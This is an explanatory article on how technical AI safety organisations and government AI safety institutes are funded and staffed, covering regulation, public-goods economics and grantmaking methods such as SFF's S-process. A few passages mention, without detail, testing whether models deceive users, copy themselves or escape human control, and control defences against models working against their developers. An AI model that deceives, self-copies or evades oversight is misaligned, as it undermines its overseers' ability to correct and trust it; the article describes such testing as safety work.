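# Funding and staffing of technical AI safety organisations and government AI safety institutes

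## Who does technical AI safety work and who pays for it

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems reliable and controllable, and on testing them for dangerous abilities. A researcher might try to trick a chatbot into giving advice on weapons, look for signs that a model is deceiving its users, or measure how well a model can break into a computer network. Policy analysis and advocacy are separate work, though some organisations do them alongside technical research.

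Most people who do technical AI safety research work for independent research organisations, government institutes or AI companies. The independent organisations, usually nonprofits, rely mainly on philanthropic grants. Governments fund their institutes from taxes, and AI companies pay their safety staff from revenue and investors' money.

### Three kinds of employer

FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, California, is a fairly typical independent organisation. Its researchers run experiments on AI models to look for inputs that make them fail (red-teaming) and to study deception and the models' inner workings. They also develop safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Other staff run workshops for researchers from companies, universities and governments.

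FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that funders had committed more than $30 million to it during 2025. This figure is the total promised that year, not an annual budget. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train at least 20 fellows annually. The main funders were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, backs the AI Safety Fund, so some industry support reaches researchers outside the industry.

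The best-known government institute is Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading models before and after release. They measure how much a model helps with a cyber attack, try to bypass its safeguards against misuse, and check whether it can copy itself or escape human control. They also brief ministers and allied governments and write testing software, including a free tool called Inspect. In mid-2026 the institute listed more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. It also funds outside research teams, with more than £15 million in grants.

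Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers alongside the people who build the models. These researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards and write safety frameworks, which set out the risks the company watches for and how it will respond. Their findings can affect a product directly. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help.

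Company researchers can study a model most closely, but outsiders have trouble checking what they report. This was one of the British government's reasons for setting up an institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, with no common standard of quality and no way for anyone else to verify the results. It added that some tests, such as those on weapons, draw on secret knowledge that only a government holds.

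All three employers recruit from much the same pool. The UK institute's chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A specialist who can test models well for a government can usually do similar work for a company.

### How the two institutes began

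The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, at the time of the first international AI Safety Summit, the government made the taskforce permanent and named it the AI Safety Institute. Its three jobs were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

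Ministers also limited the institute's role. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. Its access to models relied on a pledge that the leading companies had made to the taskforce earlier that year.

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute in the same week of November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on the risks of AI. The government placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards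 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What is law and what is voluntary

People often defend private and public spending on safety research as a stopgap "before binding regulation", while developers let outsiders examine their models voluntarily and can stop doing so. As of December 2026, these examinations are still voluntary in Britain and at the federal level in the United States. They are no longer voluntary in the European Union, and a few American states have partly moved away from a voluntary system.

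The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties apply to models whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers a systemic risk. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model.

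These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office may now demand information, require access to a model in order to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office still prefers to start with technical discussions, but in late August it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluation among the subjects of those requests.

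In July 2026, the EU agreed to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. As National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains, the Act's core requirements did not change, and the duties on general-purpose models already applied.

Even in Europe, though, the law lets a developer carry out the required evaluation itself. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for external evaluators, but waives them when a model resembles one already judged safe enough or when the developer cannot find suitable experts. A shortage of qualified evaluators is therefore enough to waive the external evaluation.

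Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, dates its start to January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and annual independent audits in Illinois begin in 2028. On that timetable, only California's law is in force as of December 2026.

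California's law covers few models. It applies only above 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that three models exceeded California's compute threshold and about fifteen more exceeded only the EU's.

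In July 2025, California's lawmakers added a requirement for developers to hire an external evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. New York's lawmakers dropped a similar clause after fierce opposition. California's law instead requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Turning these promises into legal duties makes them harder to abandon, but it creates little new testing.

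As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, covers risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and would limit what states may add in those areas. Its sponsors are still rewriting it. One of them, Lori Trahan, explained the bill in November in a way that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

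Federal testing therefore depends on agreements with developers. By June 2026 the US centre had arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess models before release. An executive order that month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order bars agencies from using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) attributes the cut to industry concerns.

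In September 2026 the heads of several large technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the commitments and points out that they contain no standard for an auditor to apply.

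The US government can nevertheless compel AI developers to act. On 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, except those on Mythos 5 for organisations outside the United States. Export controls of this kind restrict who may use a model but do not require developers to submit it for testing.

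The UK institute gets voluntary access to models before release by working closely with the companies. Twenty AI companies have also signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which are voluntary too. Because the institute has no legal power to demand access, it has to offer something in return, largely the skill of its staff, who help companies find and fix weaknesses. If those people left, the institute could lose access as well as labour. The EU's AI Office can compel access, but it still needs specialists who know what to ask for and can judge the answer.

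### Public goods, turnover and retention

Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without leaving less for others, and when nobody can easily exclude those who have not paid. Inspect, the UK institute's testing tool, comes close, because any laboratory can download it without contributing to its cost or leaving less for others. A confidential test report for a single company is different, because the company can keep it to itself. Much safety research is published as papers and free software, which makes it useful to many people but hard to sell. People therefore disagree about whether philanthropists, taxpayers, or the companies whose products create the need should pay for it.

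The turnover rate is the share of an organisation's staff who leave in a year, and it can be high even when the total number of staff is growing. If an institute employs 100 specialists on average and 25 leave during the year, its turnover rate is 25 per cent, even if it hires 40 others and ends the year larger than it began.

Retention means keeping people long enough to use their skill and experience. It can be measured by turnover or by length of service. In an organisation of steady size, 25 per cent annual turnover means people stay four years on average, and 50 per cent means they stay two. This relationship does not hold in a young organisation that is growing fast, because most people arrived recently and average service is short even if hardly anyone has left. The UK and US institutes are both about three years old, so short average service there is weak evidence of a retention problem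 without figures for departures.

Staff departures matter more in this field than the headcount suggests, because a replacement who knows just as much about machine learning may still have to learn how a particular test works, which companies will share what, and how to explain a result to a minister. Government institutes lose people they need despite having public money, unusual access and work that many researchers consider important. This raises the questions of why those people leave and who should pay for their research.

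## The public-good argument for funding safety research before regulation

A common defence of paying for AI safety research with donations or taxes comes from welfare economics. It has five steps:

1. Published safety findings are public goods.
2. Much of the harm that the research prevents would fall on people outside the company that built the AI system.
3. A company that counts only its own costs and gains will therefore fund too little of this research.
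4. Regulation or liability law could change what companies gain, but governments need years to write and enforce it.
5. Until they do, donors and governments should pay.

The argument combines two problems that need different solutions. The first is a spillover, in which a company that pays for a useful safety test also helps its rivals, who pay nothing. The second is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide on an activity. If a chatbot helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Making AI companies pay for such harm would reduce the externality but not the spillover.

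### Samuelson's condition

When people buy bread, each of them compares the price of a loaf with what that loaf is worth to them. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so its worth to society is the sum of its worth to each user. Samuelson (1954), in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, turned this into a condition for the right amount. Society should keep adding to a public good until the amount that all users together would give up for one more unit equals the cost of producing it. For n people:

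MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT

The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the quantity of private goods (roughly, money) that one person would give up for one more unit of the public good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is the quantity that society must give up to make that unit. Someone who pays alone stops when their own MRS equals MRT, much sooner than they would if they counted everyone else's benefit.

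*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Regulators, business customers and the public benefit from a published benchmark, but whoever pays for it receives only a fraction of its value. As AI improves, benchmarks need harder questions while that fraction stays just as small, so the funding shortfall grows.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Its example is an AI system that makes sexual images of a real person without consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and the developer does not pay for it.

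### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research project costs $10 million and would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. That would lower expected harm by $100 million, for a net benefit to society of $90 million. A company could do the research, but it would bear only 3 per cent of the harm, through lost customers and lawsuits. The company would not fund the project, because it would spend $10 million to reduce its own expected losses by $3 million.

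If a new liability rule makes the company bear 20 per cent of the harm, the same project is worth $20 million to it, and it pays the full cost. In general, the company pays in full whenever sH is at least C, where C is the project's cost, H is the reduction in expected harm and s is the share of harm that the company bears. Below that point, someone else has to contribute C − sH. This gap is $7 million when the company bears 3 per cent of the harm and $2 million at 8 per cent, and it reaches zero at the break-even share of 10 per cent.

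Regulation and philanthropy can therefore substitute for each other. Before the liability rule, a donor's $10 million funds a project that would not otherwise happen. After the rule, the company would fund the project itself, so the same grant only saves the company $10 million.

Liability works less well when several companies would benefit. Suppose five equal companies share the 20 per cent. Each bears 4 per cent and would gain $4 million, so none will spend $10 million alone, although together they would gain $20 million. Each has a reason to wait for a rival to pay.

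It also works less well on a company that could not afford the damages. Twenty per cent of a $10 billion accident is $2 billion, but a company with assets of $500 million can lose only $500 million. Cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point therefore saves it only $5 million, so it declines despite the rule. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a sudden $20 billion liability, but that many AI start-ups plausibly could not. It used the companies' finances in mid-2025, and the biggest start-ups have grown very quickly since, so it probably overstates the problem for them today. Even in mid-2025, the paper described competitive pressure and spillovers as at least as important.

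### What companies already pay for

Not all safety research is a public good, because companies can often profit from making their products safer. Language models still sometimes state invented facts with confidence, which has slowed their adoption in fields such as finance. A company that solved this problem would win customers, so companies have good reason to work on it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that competition should deal with frequent accidents of this kind, which annoy customers, but not with rare catastrophes. Preventing a disaster that may never happen gives a company no reliable advantage over its rivals.

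The paper's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive at best. It cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. It also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many experts wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". This fits the idea that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular, but the survey measured researchers' beliefs about spending rather than actual spending.

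Companies can underinvest even in preventing everyday accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that rents a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training data, though each addition reduces accidents by less than the last. The agencies compete for customers, so they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its improvements help every agency and it can bargain for only part of what they gain. The model excludes catastrophic risks.

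This suggests that donors should look for research that no single company could profit from and avoid work that makes a product more reliable for its buyers. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute, used to think that most of the work he cared about belonged inside the companies. He calls this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Some research needs a level of model access that only developers have. But company teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and Irving thinks independent organisations might find strategies that work.

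Some safety research also speeds up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. The method makes models better behaved and is also central to today's commercial systems. Irving wrote in an earlier essay, *Why I joined AISI*, that safety work inside companies both improves safety and accelerates progress. He thought the benefits were larger in many cases, but he found this uncomfortable. In the worked example, the $10 million project would no longer be worthwhile if it made dangerous models arrive sooner and so added more than $90 million of expected harm.

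### How large is the shortfall?

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that economic theory predicted too little investment in AI safety but that direct studies of the AI market were lacking. Economists have since produced many models, some to estimate how much society should spend and others to explain why companies in a race would spend less.

Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If AI will pose that risk within 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year to remove it could be justified.

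No amount of spending would certainly remove the danger, so Jones adds a term for how well the money works:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP that society should spend on reducing the risk, η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, counted in years of consumption. With values that Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so s is about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

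Jones's full model gives higher figures. The baseline case assumes that extinction has a 1 per cent chance over the next decade and that unlimited spending could remove half of that risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. When Jones varied the inputs across many simulations, the best level averaged above 8 per cent. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, mainly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Jones counts only people alive today, so these results don't depend on valuing future generations.

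*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe with a 1 per cent probability. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero per cent of world output, and the paper calls this underinvestment "colossal". Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026), but that is still a tiny fraction of one per cent of world output.

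Both calculations are weakest in their assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. Growiec and Prettner's planner pays for a guaranteed result, which no research programme can offer. Jones has to assume how effective spending is, and the amount he recommends can fall to zero if it is ineffective enough. Both calculations show that society should be willing to pay a great deal for research that works, but not that a particular laboratory could reduce risk with another $100 million.

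The race models cover companies' incentives. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In their model, dividing the same industry resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe and would lose its chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience for the rewards, indifference to the danger imposed on others, and the contest itself. Liability law would mostly affect the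 second.

Competition can also make a company too slow to release a product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms sometimes rush to be first and sometimes hold back to free-ride on a rival's experience. When firms hold back, knowledge about safety is the public good, and too few firms are willing to produce it.

According to these papers, companies left to themselves will probably spend too little on preventing catastrophes. This conclusion comes from assumptions about how companies behave rather than measurements of what they spend, so the size of the shortfall remains unknown.

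### Does outside money replace company money?

Crowding out happens when one party contributes less because another contributes more. If every dollar from a donor led companies to cut their own spending on safety research by a dollar, philanthropy would only raise company profits, and total spending on safety research would stay the same.

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) is the classic analysis. In its model, each person divides their income between private consumption and a gift to a public good. They care about their own consumption and the total amount of the good, but not about who provides it. Suppose the government taxes one contributor $100 and spends the money on the same good. By giving $100 less, that person can keep both their consumption and the total amount of the good at the levels they had chosen. Private gifts therefore fall by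 the amount of the tax, and the total does not change.

This result holds only under narrow conditions, which Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. The people who pay the tax must already be contributors, and the tax must be smaller than their gifts. Transferring money from people who give nothing to someone who does give will normally raise the total. A philanthropist's grant does not make any company poorer, so by the model's logic a company that was already paying would cut back by somewhat less than the grant. A company that was paying nothing, like the one that bore 3 per cent of the harm in the worked example, could not cut back at all.

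In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) argued that government spending is unlikely to crowd out private donations completely, because people also value the act of giving. This "warm glow" comes only from one's own gift, so government spending cannot fully replace it.

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) later tested the theory in a laboratory with 108 economics students. The students played in groups of three, and each chose how many of seven tokens to invest in a fund that benefited the whole group. For some students, a tax automatically put two tokens into the fund. Purely self-interested players should have ended up with three tokens each in the fund, with or without the tax. The tax raised the average by 0.57 tokens, so lower voluntary giving offset 71.5 per cent of the tax. Studies of real charities that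 Andreoni cites found much less crowding out, from about 5 to 28 per cent.

Those percentages do not apply to AI companies, which get no warm glow from giving. Companies have other reasons to pay for safety research, such as reputation, recruitment and the knowledge they gain, and a grant for outside research replaces few of these benefits. But a profit-seeking company may be quicker than a charitable person to drop a project once someone else offers to pay for it. Crowding out is therefore most likely when donors fund work that a company was about to do.

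Outside research may even lead companies to spend more on safety. Irving says that no developer had AI control defences in place when the UK institute began to study them. These are safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor their models for such behaviour. This sequence does not prove that the institute's research caused the change, but crowding out would have produced the opposite.

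### Research as a preparation for rules

Another argument for early funding, which does not depend on what companies would pay, is that lawmakers cannot write a good safety rule unless someone has worked out how to test for the danger. A law that requires "adequate" testing means little if nobody can tell an adequate test from a poor one. The independent audits promised in the White House accord have this problem. Research of this kind and regulation are complements, in that more of one makes the other more useful.

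Irving says that in his first few days at the UK institute, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments. He also cites the wide attention that the institute's more recent results on Anthropic's Mythos model received in the British and other governments. He says he has often seen technical research inform important policy decisions, though much of this happens in private, where outsiders cannot check it.

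Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organisations than the same money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The people who carry out Illinois's audits from 2028 will need training and experience before then, and a legislature cannot create those as quickly as it can create a legal duty.

The main objection is that philanthropic funding encourages companies and governments to delay contributing. The company in the worked example would have put $3 million towards a jointly funded project, but it has no reason to say so if it expects a philanthropist to cover all $10 million. A finance ministry can withhold money for evaluations for the same reason. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in AI safety, and the British government, at least, did set up and fund its own institute. Donors can reduce the problem by offering matching grants,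 which pay out only when a company or government also contributes.

More safety research will not help much if developers ignore it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and concludes that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. In the model, both companies may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they could possibly develop AI. Donors therefore cannot rely on funding more safety research to slow AI development.

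### A levy on developers

The "before regulation" part of the argument is already somewhat out of date, because the EU and California have binding rules. These rules mainly require developers to manage and disclose the risks of their own models. They do not make companies pay for independent research or for benchmarks that everyone can use. A levy would fund both directly by requiring every developer to pay into a common fund.

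A levy of $2 million on each of the five companies would fund the $10 million project. Each company would gain $4 million from the project, leaving it $2 million better off, and none could avoid paying its share. Companies might even welcome such a rule. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, says firms may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

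Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. A flat tax of this kind would raise money but would not reward developers for being careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an alternative in which the government insures disasters too large for private insurers and charges developers premiums that rise with the risk they create. Such premiums would act as a Pigouvian tax, one that makes a company pay for the harm it may do to others, and the government could spend the proceeds on safety work. The premiums would be hard to set, because insurers normally price a risk from past losses and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from.

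Another choice is whether companies should get credit against the levy for their own safety research. Without a credit, a developer that already spends heavily on safety may cut back, much as the taxed students did, but companies will be tempted to relabel ordinary research as safety research if a credit is available. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can measure how much computing power a company uses but find it harder to tell whether it went into safety or into more capable models. The same problem affects proposals for fixed shares, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge that 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then would go towards controlling superhuman AI.

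Gan also asks where a company should find the computing power if it had to devote more to safety. In the model, the company initially uses 50 per cent of its computing power to develop better models, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. Taking power from customers worsens their service now but delays nothing. Taking it from development gives safety researchers more time but postpones the benefits of better models. Taking it from customers does less harm overall if the company could switch the power used for development to serving them as soon as that work is finished. If it could not, some should come from development as well.

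In Gan's scenarios where full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51 per cent. Where the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. These probabilities follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Gan also models a single company that reallocates its own resources, so the results don't show how well a public fund would spend the money.

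A levy could also backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when only a few firms are racing, giving each of them more resources can reduce the danger, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Taking resources away could therefore increase the danger, unless the fund bought more safety than the firms gave up.

Governments could use a levy to pay for both their own evaluators and outside research. But a levy needs a law, so it cannot fund anything before lawmakers act. Until then, donors could pay for shared tests and announce from the start that they will stop when the levy begins. Companies would then have less reason to hope that someone else will always pay.

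## How grants are decided and paid

Most large donors rely on others to find projects, read proposals, question the researchers and suggest an amount. Grantmaking methods differ mainly in who does this work and how much freedom the donor gives them. These differences affect how long researchers wait and whose projects get money.

### Investigation by programme staff

At a conventional foundation, salaried programme staff investigate a project and recommend a grant. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to donors in the field, reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. One staff member leads each investigation.

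In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened this process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and staff have dropped steps that caused delays. Coefficient Giving gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after the first conversation.

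Investigation by staff suits large grants because they can discuss plans with the organisation and press for changes. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have encouraged strong grantees to propose bigger budgets, with more money for computing power and salaries. But staff may never consider researchers they don't know. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that also finds most of its grantees itself, doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives.

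Requiring fewer approvals saves time but leaves fewer people to catch a mistake. Most of the fast grants are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether they will turn out worse than slower ones.

### Calls for proposals

A funder can reach applicants it does not know by publishing a call for proposals, which sets a subject and usually a deadline. Calls suit university researchers, who are used to competing for money this way. Programme staff or outside reviewers normally choose among the applications, often after several months. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its open calls, which cover training programmes, events and similar work.

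Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran three funding calls on AI safety in 2026. One, run with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $1 million over one to two years for research on how AI systems behave when they interact. The other two closed in May, with decisions due in the summer. According to Manifund's bulletin, Schmidt Sciences had announced no recipients by 1 November, though it may have told applicants privately.

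Calls also take a lot of applicants' time. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project run within Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants. If each application took one working day, the applicants spent about two and a half working years in total. Some funders therefore ask for less at the start. The initial application for Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for policy work rather than technical research, should take under an hour. Astralis expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

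### Advisers and regrantors

Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors. Its staff design a giving strategy and recommend grants, and the donor usually makes the final decision. Longview looks for advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year. Donors of more than $100,000 can join its private funds, where Longview's staff choose the grants. Researchers can rarely apply, because Longview finds most projects itself and only occasionally publishes a call for applications.

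Longview also ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone could donate to. Longview reported that 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690. Because the money was already in the fund, staff could act on urgent requests within days. Longview is now closing the fund.

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to another person or organisation, who then chooses the recipients. On Manifund's website, each regrantor decides independently, and a researcher can receive the money within days. Manifund funded about 167 projects with $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026, an average of about $42,000 each. One Manifund regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, runs a $500,000 fund. He mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and decides in about a week.

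Regranting works best for small, urgent projects in a subject the regrantor knows well. A regrantor who already knows a researcher needs less time to check them, but relying on these relationships also favours researchers who know regrantors. Manifund publishes proposals and grants, so outsiders can at least see who funded whom.

### Small grants and prizes

BlueDot Impact, which began by running courses on AI safety, started making grants on a large scale in 2026. Applications for its Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 take 15 minutes, and the average wait is five days. People who want to move into AI safety full-time can apply for up to $200,000, with an average wait of 12 days. New projects can get $20,000 to $200,000 in about four weeks. These grants let BlueDot try out many people who have no track record. It introduces the founders of new projects to larger funders, including Coefficient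 Giving and Longview.

A prize pays for finished work, so the judges don't have to guess whether an applicant will succeed. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research into AI systems that accept correction or let people switch them off. In the first nine months of 2026 it paid $75,000 in prizes and $132,000 in ordinary grants, which went to eight of more than 100 applicants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers a much larger prize, of $5 million to $20 million, for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Independent supervisors would oversee the companies as they helped check one another for security risks before releasing models. Groups pursuing a prize have to cover their own costs until they succeed, which excludes those without savings, so SFF will also consider ordinary grants to people preparing an inspection.

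### The S-process

SFF divides most of its money with an algorithm called the S-process, short for "simulation process". It was set up for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. The method, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, combines the opinions of several part-time evaluators without making them vote on each grant:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant they assess, showing how much each further dollar would be worth. The curve falls as the applicant gets more money and reaches zero where extra money would do no good.
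2. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much the funder values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. The algorithm hands out the budget in small amounts. Each amount goes to the evaluator whom the funder values most at that point, who passes it to the applicant that they value most.
5. The funder looks at the result and can change it.

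Suppose a funder has $500,000 and the algorithm hands it out $100,000 at a time. The evaluators, Ana and Ben, have scored three applicants: a laboratory, a benchmark project and a theory group.

| Evaluator and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, laboratory | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ana, benchmark project | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Ana, theory group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, laboratory | 6 | 4 | 2 |
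| Ben, benchmark project | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, theory group | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The funder trusts Ana slightly more. The funder's scores for the successive amounts that Ana directs are 10, 8, 6 and 4, and for Ben they are 7, 5 and 3. The algorithm then runs as follows:

| Step | Funder's scores | Who directs the money | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana 10, Ben 7 | Ana | Laboratory (10) |
| 2 | Ana 8, Ben 7 | Ana | Benchmark project (9) |
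| 3 | Ana 6, Ben 7 | Ben | Theory group (8) |
| 4 | Ana 6, Ben 5 | Ana | Laboratory (7) |
| 5 | Ana 4, Ben 5 | Ben | Theory group (5) |

The laboratory and the theory group get $200,000 each, and the benchmark project gets $100,000. The theory group gets its $200,000 because Ben is enthusiastic about it, even though Ana thinks it is worthless. The S-process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everybody quite likes, as SFF intended. If the algorithm had used the average of Ana's and Ben's scores, the theory group would have got $100,000 and the benchmark project $200,000.

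Since 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also included a simulated evaluator whose curves average those of all the other evaluators. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $919,000 for FAR.AI, of which $676,000 came from the simulated evaluator. It lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, a group that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, nearly all of it from three evaluators in what SFF calls its Freedom Track. Without the simulated evaluator, a widely liked organisation such as FAR.AI might have received much less.

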